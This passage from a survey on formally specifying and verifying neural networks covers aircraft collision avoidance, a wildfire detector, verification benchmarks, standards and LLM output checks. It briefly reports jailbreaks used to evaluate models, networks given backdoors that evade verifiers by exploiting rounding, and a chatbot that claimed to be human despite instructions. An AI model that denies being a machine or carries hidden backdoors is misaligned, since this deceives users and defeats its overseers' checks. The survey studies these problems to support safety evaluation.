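The first condition has two parts: inputs that mean something individually make a property easier to state, and having few inputs makes it easier to prove. An engineer can write "if the intruder is more than 55,947 feet away", but nobody can say what should follow if the 417th pixel is brighter than 0.6. The bearing estimator has 400 to 800 inputs, according to Ladner and colleagues. Because these are sensor readings, engineers could state that signs of damage should not lengthen the estimated life, but checking this for every possible series of readings proved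 too hard. Google's controller reads thousands of sensors, but this was not an obstacle because its rule restricts only the settings it sends out.

A trusted reference gives the most complete specification because it determines the right output for every input. Engineers still used networks for ACAS Xu, the CERN tower and the artificial pancreas because the references were too large or too slow for the hardware. These systems are exceptions to Bollig's remark that anyone with a formula for the right output would probably not need the network. A network that matches its reference perfectly also reproduces the reference's mistakes.

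Specifying a property takes the least knowledge when people only need to agree on the direction in which an output should change. Equifax doesn't know anyone's correct score, but it can say which way the score should move when an input changes. The resulting property is weak, because a network that gives every applicant the same score satisfies it. Software must also be able to produce the change in the input. Doctors would agree that more bleeding should not make a retina look healthier, but no simple formula adds realistic bleeding to a photograph the way Elbit's software adds a stronger fire.

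A threshold set in advance makes violations easier to interpret. Refaeli and colleagues explain that Elbit chose its alarm threshold to meet a required false-alarm rate. Every counterexample to the blur property is therefore a missed fire, whereas a counterexample to monotonicity may be harmless. But a threshold can be wrong. Some of BCOOLER's constraints blocked good actions, and Trane's engineers helped relax them.

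Being able to override a system's output helps engineers enforce a safety property, but not specify it. If software can read the inputs and evaluate both sides of an input-output property, it can check the property for the current case, which takes far less computation than proving it for all cases. The difficulty is finding a safe replacement for the rejected output. A cooling plant can switch to a neutral state and a pump can pause insulin delivery, but there is no neutral advisory for an aircraft on a collision course.

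### How the wildfire detector got around the problem of images

Seshia and colleagues classified the properties that researchers had written for neural networks by 2018. The categories included robustness, input-output relations, monotonicity, fairness and requirements on the whole system. They argued that it is very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify the task of a network that imitates human perception. However, engineers can usually say precisely what the system around the network, such as a vehicle or plant, should do.

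TaxiNet fits this account. Boeing could specify where the aircraft should be, but not which images show an aircraft two metres left of the line. A requirement on the whole system also doesn't automatically give a requirement for the network. In earlier work on emergency braking, some of the same researchers derived constraints on a network's inputs from the braking requirement. Seshia and colleagues describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

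Elbit's classifier appears to contradict the argument, since it takes images and has a formal requirement to detect fires. Another idea from Seshia and colleagues explains how this was possible. They distinguish the raw input $x$, such as the pixels, from a short description $s$ of the scene, such as which objects are present and where. A function $R$ renders the description as an image, so $x=R(s)$. One can then write the property about $s$:

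$$\forall s.\;\; P(s)\Rightarrow Q\big(f(R(s))\big)$$

Seshia and colleagues used rendering to define a kind of robustness in which similar scenes must lead to similar outputs, but rendering can help define any input-output property. In Elbit's case, $s$ consists of the fire's position within the pixel (two coordinates), the width of the blur and the fire's intensity, and the sensor manufacturer's blur function does the rendering. The first condition holds for $s$ although it fails for $x$, because $s$ has four numbers with a physical meaning instead of 1,250 pixel values.

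The method depends on $R$ being accurate. Refaeli and colleagues report that laboratory measurements confirmed that the blur function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. A laboratory can measure this error because the appearance of a distant fire depends almost entirely on the optics. The function renders only the fire, so each proof still covers only one background.

Other researchers have trained a network to render the images, as Sydney Katz and colleagues did for runways. Trained renderers make it possible to specify properties for many more tasks, but the evidence that their images are realistic comes from samples. The uncertainty about what the camera might capture is then in the renderer instead of the property.

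### Hard to state, hard to encode and hard to prove

A property can take one line to state and still be extremely hard to prove. The verification contest includes a set of tasks, called SAT ReLU, designed to show this. Each task uses a small network built from a random logic puzzle with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. The specification is a few inequalities, but deciding whether it holds amounts to solving the puzzle.

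Elbit's two properties show the same thing on a real network. Both are short formulas about the same classifier, but the verifier settled every monotonicity query and timed out on most of the blur queries. Refaeli and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of parameters and the structure of the property. The blur queries also include the network that imitates the blur function, which adds about 18,500 weights, so the extra parameters may not fully explain the gap.

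Before a stated property can be proved, someone has to encode it in a form that verifiers accept. An earlier paper on Elbit's detector, also titled *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), named producing formal specifications as one of the project's main challenges. It formulated properties such as monotonicity conceptually, but a version that a verifier could process appeared only in 2026.

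One set of contest tasks uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. Engineers know exactly which constraints a solution must satisfy. The power flowing into each node must equal the power flowing out, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. Some of these constraints contain sines and cosines, which the contest's original file format could not express, so the proposers built the calculation of each violation into the network itself. The verifier then only had to check whether one output stayed below a tolerance. The new version of the format accepts nonlinear operations, which should make such workarounds less common.

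Encoding can also change the system under study. A learned index is a set of small networks that predicts where a database has stored a record. The first network chooses which of the others makes the final prediction, and verifiers have trouble with that choice. The tasks' proposers say, in an explanation reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, that they trained one larger network to replace the set. *NN4SysBench*, which introduced these tasks, describes them as a compatible version with roughly the same difficulty for verifiers. The tasks are therefore a fair test for verifiers, but a proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original index.

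Faster verifiers would help with Elbit's timeouts, and a richer file format helps with the grid. Neither would help with pedestrian detection, because nobody can state the property to be verified.

### How common domain requirements are in the verification contest

The annual contest shows which properties verification researchers work on. The table below sorts the 2026 benchmarks by type of property, based on their proposers' descriptions, whereas Ladner and colleagues group them by type of network. A benchmark counts as local robustness if it requires a given sample's label to stay the same when the sample is changed. It counts as a domain requirement if the required output comes from the application, for example from a physical limit, an error bound or a direction of change. The third group contains tasks generated to test verifiers.

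| Group | Benchmarks | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain requirement | ACAS Xu, cersyve, cGAN, Collins RUL, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf, NN4Sys | 8 | 684 |
| Local robustness | Certified training, CIFAR-100, CORA, Dist Shift, MalBeWare, MetaRoom, safeNLP, TinyImageNet, traffic signs, VGG16, ViT, YOLO | 12 | 2,377 |
| Verifier test | ReluSplitter, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLLVerifyBench | 4 | 312 |

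The table covers the contest's regular track, the benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams voted for. MalBeWare, a malware classifier, is in the robustness group only because of its listed application.

Several other placements are debatable. Stricter criteria would exclude LinearizeNN, which compares a network with a linear approximation of it; cGAN, which checks an image generator by running a second network on its images; and Collins RUL, which mixes robustness with other properties. That would leave five domain requirements. Looser criteria would add MetaRoom, which moves a camera, and Dist Shift, which slants handwritten digits, for a total of ten. Domain requirements therefore make up between five and ten of the 24 benchmarks, and between 16% and 25% of the tasks. The number of benchmarks is the better measure because safeNLP, which classifies sentences, accounts for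 almost a third of all tasks.

The two main groups differ in their number of inputs. Five of the eight domain requirements have six inputs or fewer, and none has more than about 800. Eleven of the twelve robustness benchmarks have at least 784, and VGG16 has about 150,000. This fits the first condition, although cGAN and LinearizeNN have so few inputs only because a trained network renders the images. It also fits the idea that researchers specify robustness when individual inputs mean too little to write a more specific property.

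Domain requirements have become more common since the contest began. In 2020, most benchmarks were image classifiers, and VNN-COMP's repository lists ACAS Xu as the exception with defined input-output relationships. The growth appears to have slowed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) already included all eight domain requirements in the table among its 25 benchmarks, two of them in the extended track for less popular benchmarks.

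### Whether researchers choose systems that are easy to specify

All of this evidence comes from systems that researchers chose to study. If they prefer systems whose safety properties are easy to write as formulas, the published record will make formal specification look more widely possible than it is.

The contest's benchmarks probably reflect what verifiers can handle. Proposers design their own benchmarks, and the teams that build verifiers vote on which ones enter the regular track. In 2026, all four benchmarks that exist only in the new, more expressive file format ended up in the extended track. Proposers also adapt networks to suit the verifiers. They replaced most of the YOLO object detector with a much smaller network and reduced the number of layers in the ViT image classifier. The same few networks also recur. Four of the 30 benchmarks across both tracks draw on ACAS Xu, and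 LinearizeNN reuses the taxiing network of Sydney Katz and colleagues, so the eight domain requirements represent less independent experience than their number suggests.

The research literature has a similar bias. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and June 2025, selected from 916 search results across four digital libraries. Sixteen concern controllers or policies learned by trial and error, and seven concern perception, including networks that label every part of an image. These counts are rough because the review's categories mix applications with types of network. As the review describes them, the seven perception studies check robustness, flag unfamiliar inputs or make verification more efficient, and none defines what a correct detection is.

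Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies concentrate on small and medium-sized networks, that many use small benchmarks, and that few test their methods in real conditions. Only seven discuss their limitations explicitly, and another six do so in part. The review also includes only papers that apply formal methods to machine learning, so it would miss teams that gave up looking for a usable property and, as is probable in such cases, never published.

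The objection doesn't affect the individual results. Marabou proved the vancomycin property, whatever reasons Sirman and colleagues had for choosing that drug. But the objection does mean that the record can't be used to estimate how many deployed systems could have a formal property. It also weakens the case for the first condition, since researchers may have chosen networks with five inputs because verifiers can handle them.

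The literature may also omit properties that people could state, because researchers who want a proof have little reason to publish a property that no verifier can check. AIDANET suggests that even properties today's verifiers could check can go unexamined.

Companies that already had a system and then looked for properties to specify provide better evidence, because they didn't choose the system for its ease of specification. Elbit, Boeing, Google and Equifax all specified properties, but these covered only part of what each company wanted from its system. Google's limits on settings don't ensure that the plant runs efficiently, and Equifax's monotone scores may still predict defaults badly.

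Even in these cases, ease of specification can affect which part of the system has a specified property. Refaeli and colleagues specified only the classifier in Elbit's detector. If the network that selects patches for the classifier overlooks a fire, the detector can miss it regardless of what has been proved about the classifier.

A fairer test would begin with a list that nobody compiled with verification in mind, such as the FDA's list of authorised devices that use machine learning. Researchers could draw a random sample, try to write a safety property for each device, and record the failures as well. For devices that read images, the example of IDx-DR suggests that researchers would often specify a required detection rate instead of a formula for the correct output.

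## Who wrote the specifications, and who checked them?

Katz and colleagues published the ten ACAS Xu properties in their paper on the verifier Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts nine and credits them to the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software. Both accounts of their origin can be right, because Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, had also developed the networks. If so, one small group built the networks, wrote the requirements, checked them and decided which violations mattered.

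Other systems had other authors, who tended to write different things.

| Author | Cases | What they usually write | What would expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification researchers, alone or with a system's designers | ACAS Xu, vancomycin dosing | A formula about the network that a verifier can handle | A counterexample that turns out to be harmless |
| Manufacturers' engineers | Elbit, Boeing, Equifax | A direction of change or a limit that follows from the product's purpose | Tests within the company |
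| Standards committees | IEEE 2846, the ACAS Xu standard | Assumptions, test cases and development steps | Comments on a draft |
| Regulators | UN Regulation 157, the FDA's glucose sensor rule | Limits for the whole product | Accidents and failed tests |
| Plant operators | Google's data centres, BCOOLER | Allowed ranges for settings and readings | Conflicts and wasted energy in daily use |

Verification researchers have the network's weights and know what a verifier accepts, so they can write a formula about the network itself, but they can't keep a product off the market. Regulators have that power, but in these cases none has written a formula about a network's inputs and outputs. UN Regulation 157, for example, would apply unchanged if a carmaker replaced its network with ordinary software. Requirements that don't refer to the network last longer, because a formula about five inputs no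 longer applies once a redesign adds a sixth.

Manufacturers' engineers know best what a product is for, but they also decide how much to reveal. Elbit keeps the ranges in its blur property confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they are wide enough. The property's lower limit for a fire's intensity came from simulations of what the classifier could already detect. This is a practical way to set a realistic target, but the requirement then partly reflects the existing performance of the network it is meant to test.

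### Properties inferred from a trained network

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, go much further in this direction. Their program, also called Prophecy, examines a trained network and infers properties of the form

$$\forall x.\;\; \sigma(F_\ell(x))\Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

A person supplies $P$, a condition on the output of the network $F$, such as "the output is the digit 2". Prophecy searches for $\sigma$, a condition on $F_\ell(x)$, the values of the units in one inner layer $\ell$ for the input $x$.

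To find it, Prophecy runs the network on a large set of typical inputs. For each one it records which units in the layer are on, meaning their value is above zero, and whether the output satisfied $P$. It then trains a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the output from the units. A small tree might test whether unit 3 is on and then whether unit 1 is off. If every recorded input that passed both tests produced a 2, that path through the tree becomes a rule. Prophecy can also compare the units' exact values with thresholds.

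So far the rule is only a pattern in the data. Prophecy tests it on new data and can then pass it to the verifier Marabou, which searches for a counterexample within a box around the recorded inputs. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the problem, first by fixing the layer's values to those of a single recorded input, and then by fixing the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds because it only confirms what the network did on one known input. A proved rule may therefore cover a large region or only a single input.

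Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the program on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One rule described 917 training images, all of them twos that the network classified correctly. Among new images that fitted the rule, 94.7% were twos that the network classified correctly. A rule for fives had no exceptions in either the training data or the new data, and it covered 78% of the fives that the network classified correctly.

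Another rule predicts that the network will misread the image, and it was right for 80% of the new images it applied to. This rule has the same mathematical form as the one for fives, but nobody wants the network to behave that way. Prophecy can find regularities in what a network does, and Marabou can sometimes prove them, but neither can determine whether the behaviour is desirable. Only $P$, which a person wrote, expresses what someone wants. Gopinath and colleagues call the rules "likely specifications", a name that is accurate only if someone reviews them and adopts them as requirements.

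Inferred rules are useful even if nobody adopts them. The runtime check that rejected some of TaxiNet's images used similar patterns, and a rule only has to predict errors to be useful in such a check.

### What the standards ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It comes closest of the four main standards and guidance documents to specifying properties, but it defines only general ones, such as stability, and the developer has to choose the set of inputs and the permitted change. For Boeing's image classifier, that choice determined whether the verifier proved every case or none.

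ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, replace or withdraw. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, then argue from evidence that the component meets them. It sets no required detection rate for pedestrians and contains no formula that a perception network must satisfy.

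In aviation, EASA published Issue 02 of its guidance for machine learning in March 2024. Applicants themselves must specify how stable and robust their model should be, because the acceptable levels depend on the use. They must test it under disturbances that represent its operating conditions, including unusual cases such as snow or fog for a camera. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations.

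Issue 02 also asks applicants to bound the gap $G$ between the error rate measured in development and the error rate in operation. One formula it gives is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and $d$ measures how many different patterns this type of network could fit. A network with 100,000 weights can easily have a $d$ of 100,000. With a million training images, the formula then guarantees only that the error rate in operation is less than 55 percentage points higher than in development. Reducing this to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests that applicants could instead derive bounds from a large separate test set.

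EASA's newer documents are still proposals. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. A rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and sets out a general framework for all of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link this framework to the existing regulations. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. However, Ryan (2026) reported the same month, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

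The industry's planned aviation standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is also unfinished. The standards bodies responsible for it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), formed a joint committee in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities. The standard's target date appears to have slipped from December 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in June. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the draft a process standard, so it will probably regulate how a company develops and documents a network and leave the network's properties to the company.

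None of the four contains a property that a particular product must satisfy. This is reasonable, since no single number could suit both a bearing estimator and a landing system. But it leaves the applicant to choose the property, which can make a proof easy or impossible, and the regulator then has to judge whether the applicant chose well.

### How people find out that a requirement is wrong

Aviation engineers distinguish between verifying a system (checking that it meets a requirement) and validating the requirement (checking that it is the right one). A verifier does only the first. Issue 02 tells applicants to validate the requirements for turning a trained model into working software, but they can't do this by proving another theorem about the same network.

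The usual method is expert review, which works well for a short formula in familiar units. A pilot could probably spot an error in "the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away". But the verifier receives an encoded version that is much harder to read. Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the VNN-LIB file format for an image of ordinary benchmark size. The specification's author also has to negate the requirement by hand, because the verifier searches for violations. The missing "NOT" in CERN's printed code for its cooling tower is an error of this sort, and reviewers who saw only the formula in the text would not have found it. Newer languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle let the author write something close to the original formula, then generate the long version automatically.

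At least in the published cases, counterexamples have led to more corrections of requirements than reviews have. Because of them, researchers accepted the violations of ACAS Xu property 2 and proposed a weaker condition for VerticalCAS. A counterexample can show that a requirement is too strict, but not that it is too weak.

One way to detect a weak requirement is to look for a bad system that would satisfy it. For example, a heating valve that never opens satisfies "at most 10% open above 25 °C" but leaves the building cold all winter. The vancomycin property has the same weakness. This check requires only thought, yet few of the published studies report trying it.

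Incidents can reveal situations that nobody considered when writing the specification. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after one crew followed its TCAS advisory and the other followed a contrary instruction from air traffic control. Engineers later changed TCAS to better detect when one aircraft is not complying and reverse its advice. There seems to be no public record of a similar correction to a formula for a learned system, partly because few such systems are in service. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

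Mistakes in a rule are easier to find when software enforces it at runtime, because each blocked output produces a record that engineers can examine to see whether the network or the rule was at fault. A property proved before deployment produces no such records unless someone also monitors it in use.

### Numbers that mean something else

Even a well-chosen requirement can lose its meaning on the way to the verifier. Suppose the software for the heating valve converts each temperature $T$ before passing it to the network:

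$$x=\frac{T-20}{10}$$

A room temperature of 25 °C is converted to $x=0.5$. If the person writing the specification forgets the conversion and writes the condition as $x>25$, the verifier checks what the network does in rooms hotter than 270 °C. The proof may be correct, but it doesn't cover any temperature that a real room would reach.

To close this embedding gap, Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full argument into three steps. Let $e$ be the code that converts real quantities into the network's inputs, $u$ the code that converts its outputs back, and $s$ the program that uses the result. The steps are

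$$\Xi(f),\qquad \forall g.\;\Xi(g)\Rightarrow\Phi(u\circ g\circ e),\qquad \forall h.\;\Phi(h)\Rightarrow\Psi(s(h))$$

$\Xi$ concerns the network's raw numbers, $\Phi$ concerns degrees and valve openings, and $\Psi$ concerns the whole heating program. A verifier such as Marabou proves only $\Xi(f)$. The vancomycin proof had a similar structure, but here the conversion between raw numbers and physical quantities is a separate step, so nobody can leave it out unnoticed.

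Some conversions cause trouble even when the specification's author remembers them. Software may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers handle the whole range from 0 to 1 more easily than two separate values. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the input never takes. Checking the two values separately avoids this, but ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations to check.

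According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle is the only language so far that lets a specification include the conversions and translates the result for the verifier. Two of them helped develop Vehicle, so they are not neutral judges, but the problem exists whether or not Vehicle solves it. Vehicle can't help with a mistake that occurs before the software receives a number. BCOOLER's 45 °F limit applied to a sensor reading, and no conversion code could have determined which of two disagreeing thermometers was right.

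### Exact proofs and rounded software

A proof can also fail to carry over because computers round. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as $x$ rises. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that the mathematical function is monotonic therefore does not hold for the program.

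A fall of 0.00000006 wouldn't matter to a credit score or a heating valve. Rounding matters more if the network only just satisfies its property or if someone exploits the rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

One solution would be to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to whole networks, whose expected answers they had established. Each verifier had 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and were inconclusive on the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one verifier classified ten faulty programs as safe.

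The most productive verifier, CBMC, gave 371 right answers and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 programs. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, report that a programming error had caused earlier versions to produce as many as 295 wrong answers on the same programs. The error went unnoticed until they tested ESBMC on programs whose answers they already knew.

The verifiers did worst on networks from the annual verification contest, which have 64 to 512 units. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 tasks in one group, and no verifier solved any of the 35 in another. The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units each, are in the same size range. Verifiers therefore still cannot prove properties of the actual software for most of the networks whose formulas researchers have verified in exact arithmetic.

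The same study has some evidence that rounding seldom changes the result. Manino and colleagues converted 208 contest tasks with known counterexamples into C and could still reproduce the violation in all but two. This is weaker evidence about proofs, because rounding could invalidate a proof by making any single input fail.

Engineers can also leave a margin, for example by proving that the valve never opens more than 9.9% when the limit is 10%. The margin must exceed the largest possible rounding error, which depends on the order of the calculations. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. ONNX, the usual file format for trained networks, doesn't specify this order, and parallel processors can change it. A runtime check avoids the problem because it compares the limit with the number the software computed.

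## Is there anything comparable for what a language model says?

Companies already run general-purpose language models under one kind of formal runtime check, which controls the format of the text. The format matters because the software that receives a model's answer often can't use it if a bracket is missing.

### Output that has to fit a grammar

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$, and the surrounding software draws one. In constrained decoding, that software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero. If $L$ is the set of valid texts and $y$ is the text so far, the permitted tokens are

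$$M(y)=\{\,t\in V:\; yt \text{ is the beginning of some text in } L\,\}$$

Suppose a company wants a field called "eligible" to contain either "true" or "false". When the model reaches that field, it might assign a probability of 30% to "true", 10% to "false" and 60% to "probably". The software removes "probably" and rescales the rest, which leaves 75% for "true" and 25% for "false".

The model therefore can't produce an invalid beginning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The software computes the permitted tokens in advance for each schema (a description of the required fields), so the check adds almost no delay. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) notes that OpenAI and other providers have built schema support into their commercial services. So constrained decoding, like Google's limits on cooling settings, is a formal safety property that ordinary software enforces in normal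 operation. It has a small gap, because an answer that reaches its length limit stops with the last bracket still open, which leaves a valid beginning but not a complete answer.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. "True" fits the schema whether or not the person is eligible, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about database queries that are grammatical but wrong. In the example, the format also hides useful information, because the model put most of its probability on an answer that the schema doesn't allow. Adding "unknown" as a third allowed value would help.

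*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) divides the aim into keeping the output always in $L$ and making it as useful as possible. Software can test membership of $L$ at every step but usually can't measure usefulness while the model is running, so most methods enforce the structure and otherwise stay close to the model's original probabilities.

### Answers checked against a written policy

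Amazon sells a service that does check content, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its platform for running language models. The customer supplies a document such as a staff handbook. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying method, in which a language model translates the document into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

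Suppose the handbook contains the sentence "Full-time employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service." With $F$ for "works full-time", $m$ for months of service and $E$ for "may take leave", one translation is

$$E \;\Leftrightarrow\; (F \wedge m\ge 12)$$

An employee writes that she has worked full-time for ten months and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot answers yes. A language model turns this exchange into the facts $F$ and $m=10$ and the claim $E$. The solver can then test the claim and its opposite against the policy and the facts:

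- If the claim can't be true, the answer contradicts the policy.
- If the opposite can't be true, the answer follows from the policy.
- If either could be true, the policy doesn't settle the question.

Here $m\ge 12$ is false, so $E$ must be false, and the answer contradicts the policy. The company can block the answer or have the chatbot try again.

The solver's part is dependable, but the translation may not be. The sentence in the handbook could equally well become

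$$(F \wedge m\ge 12)\;\Rightarrow\; E$$

This version states who is entitled to take leave but not who isn't. It therefore doesn't determine whether someone with ten months' service is entitled to it, so the solver does not flag the wrong answer. Both are reasonable readings of the English, and a lawyer might even prefer the second, since another clause could grant leave earlier.

A plain mistake can also go unnoticed. If the translation has $m\le 12$ instead of $m\ge 12$, a test with a part-time employee still gives the right result, because part-time employees don't qualify under either formula. But for the full-time employee with ten months' service, the reversed inequality would confirm the chatbot's false answer.

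The exchange also needs translating. The software can get a value for $m$ from "I started last spring" only if it has today's date. If the chatbot adds that her manager can't refuse, the solver can't check that claim unless the formal policy has a variable for refusals.

Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%. This is the company's own figure for the best case, so a customer with an awkwardly written policy would need to measure accuracy on its own questions.

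*Position* (2026) argues for this kind of design, which combines neural networks with symbolic checkers. If a language model only translates and a solver decides, the decision remains sound, whereas a language model acting as the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers. The paper cites a system that solved 95% of miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a proof checker certifying every step. But people had already stated those problems formally, which is the difficult part for a staff handbook.

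Some rules cannot be translated well into a program that checks them. *interwhen* (2026), which uses language models to turn policies into such programs, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of rules that are hard to check. A company can leave such rules in English and have another model judge each answer against them, but the judgments can then depend on the order of the rules, which makes no difference in logic. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such judge shifted by up to 7.4 percentage points when the same rules were reordered.

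### A filter for "Are you a robot?"

Researchers have also proved properties of networks that process language. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, started from proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when someone asks. They trained a small filter network to recognise the question, so that ordinary software could send a fixed reply, rather than trying to prove that a chatbot would disclose this itself.

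An existing language model with 22 million weights first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should place sentences with similar meanings close together. The filter takes 30 numbers and has layers of 128 and 2 units, or about 4,000 weights. Casadio and colleagues had 3,400 versions of the question, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". They drew a box $B_i$ around the embedding of each one and required of the filter $N$ that

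$$\forall x\in B_i.\;\; \mathrm{class}(N(x))=\text{asks about identity}$$

This is local robustness again, and its value depends on which sentences fall inside the boxes. To test this, programs were used to generate 144,500 rewordings by dropping or repeating words, swapping letters and so on. The table gives results for three filters, each trained to be robust on the type of box in its row.

| Box around each question | Boxes proved | Rewordings that fall inside a box |
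|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 in each direction | 98.2% | 2.0% |
| Cube extending 0.05 in each direction | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Smallest box around several rewordings of the question | 45.1% | 47.7% |

The last column shows that the boxes in the first row contain almost no sentences except the ones at their centres, so that row's result is less of a success than it looks. Building the boxes from actual rewordings gives a much better compromise. However, the 47.7% includes rewordings in boxes that the verifier could not prove, so the proofs cover a smaller share. The rewordings are also mostly typing errors and small grammatical changes, so a question like "Is there anyone behind this?" may be outside every box.

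A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If that sentence's embedding falls in a proved box, the filter will provably misclassify it. The proof doesn't cover the 22-million-weight model that computes the embeddings. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification.

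The researchers accept some false alarms because a chatbot that discloses too often that it is a machine does little harm. They also tried instructing a chatbot, Vicuna-13b, to answer every question about whether it was human with a fixed sentence, but in at least five cases it said it was human. Newer models probably follow such an instruction more reliably than Vicuna-13b, which dates from 2023, but instructing a model of any size doesn't prove that it will comply.

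### Statistical certificates for harmful answers

Nobody has proved a comparable property for every prompt to a model with billions of weights. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* that such a property would not be informative, because some possible conversations will lead any language model to a catastrophic answer and so every model would fail. They instead estimate the probability of a catastrophic answer.

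Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, developed a programming language for writing this kind of specification. It has three parts: a distribution $D$ from which to draw prompts $p$, a test that accepts or rejects the model's answer $M(p)$, and a required probability, for example

$$\Pr_{p\sim D}\big[\mathrm{acceptable}(M(p))\big]\ge 0.99$$

One can check it by drawing prompts independently, counting the acceptable answers and calculating a confidence interval. If none of 50 answers is unacceptable, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 7.1%, which is too wide to establish the 99% above.

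Chaudhary and colleagues describe an earlier specification for bias. It compares a model's answers to prompts that differ in the group of people they mention, with randomly chosen jailbreaks (text intended to get around a model's safety training) added to the prompts. Like monotonicity, this property relates two runs. *Lumos* tests Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, by asking it what the car should do in generated driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, the model's answers were wrong or unsafe with a probability of at least 90%.

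Wang and colleagues applied the idea to whole conversations. They took dangerous questions from a public test set, linked those with similar meanings, and drew sequences of questions from the resulting network. With $r_i$ for the model's $i$-th answer and $J$ for a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer, they bounded

$$\Pr_{\gamma\sim D}\big[\,\exists i.\; J(r_i)=1\,\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the sequence of questions. For DeepSeek-R1 and questions about cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded 70% when the researchers drew the questions at random and used jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risk among the models tested, all of which newer ones have since replaced. Some of the researchers work for Amazon. Amazon Science's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* attributes Nova's result largely to built-in guardrails that block answers, so that certificate describes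 the model and its filters together.

Such a certificate gives much better evidence than a few prompts that an expert found alarming. But the 95% confidence accounts only for the randomness of sampling questions from $D$, and real attackers don't draw their questions from $D$. The judge $J$ was also a language model, and its mistakes directly affect the bound. In the terms used for medical devices, these are measured rates that could serve as acceptance thresholds if someone set a required value.

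### Exact bounds for a single prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound the probability that a language model's answer to one fixed prompt passes a fixed test, without sampling. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the exact probability of that answer. The BEAVER program explores the most probable answers first and tests each one. If the answers found so far that pass have a total probability of 60% and those that fail have a total of 25%, the remaining 15% is unexplored, so the probability of a passing answer is between 60% and 75%.

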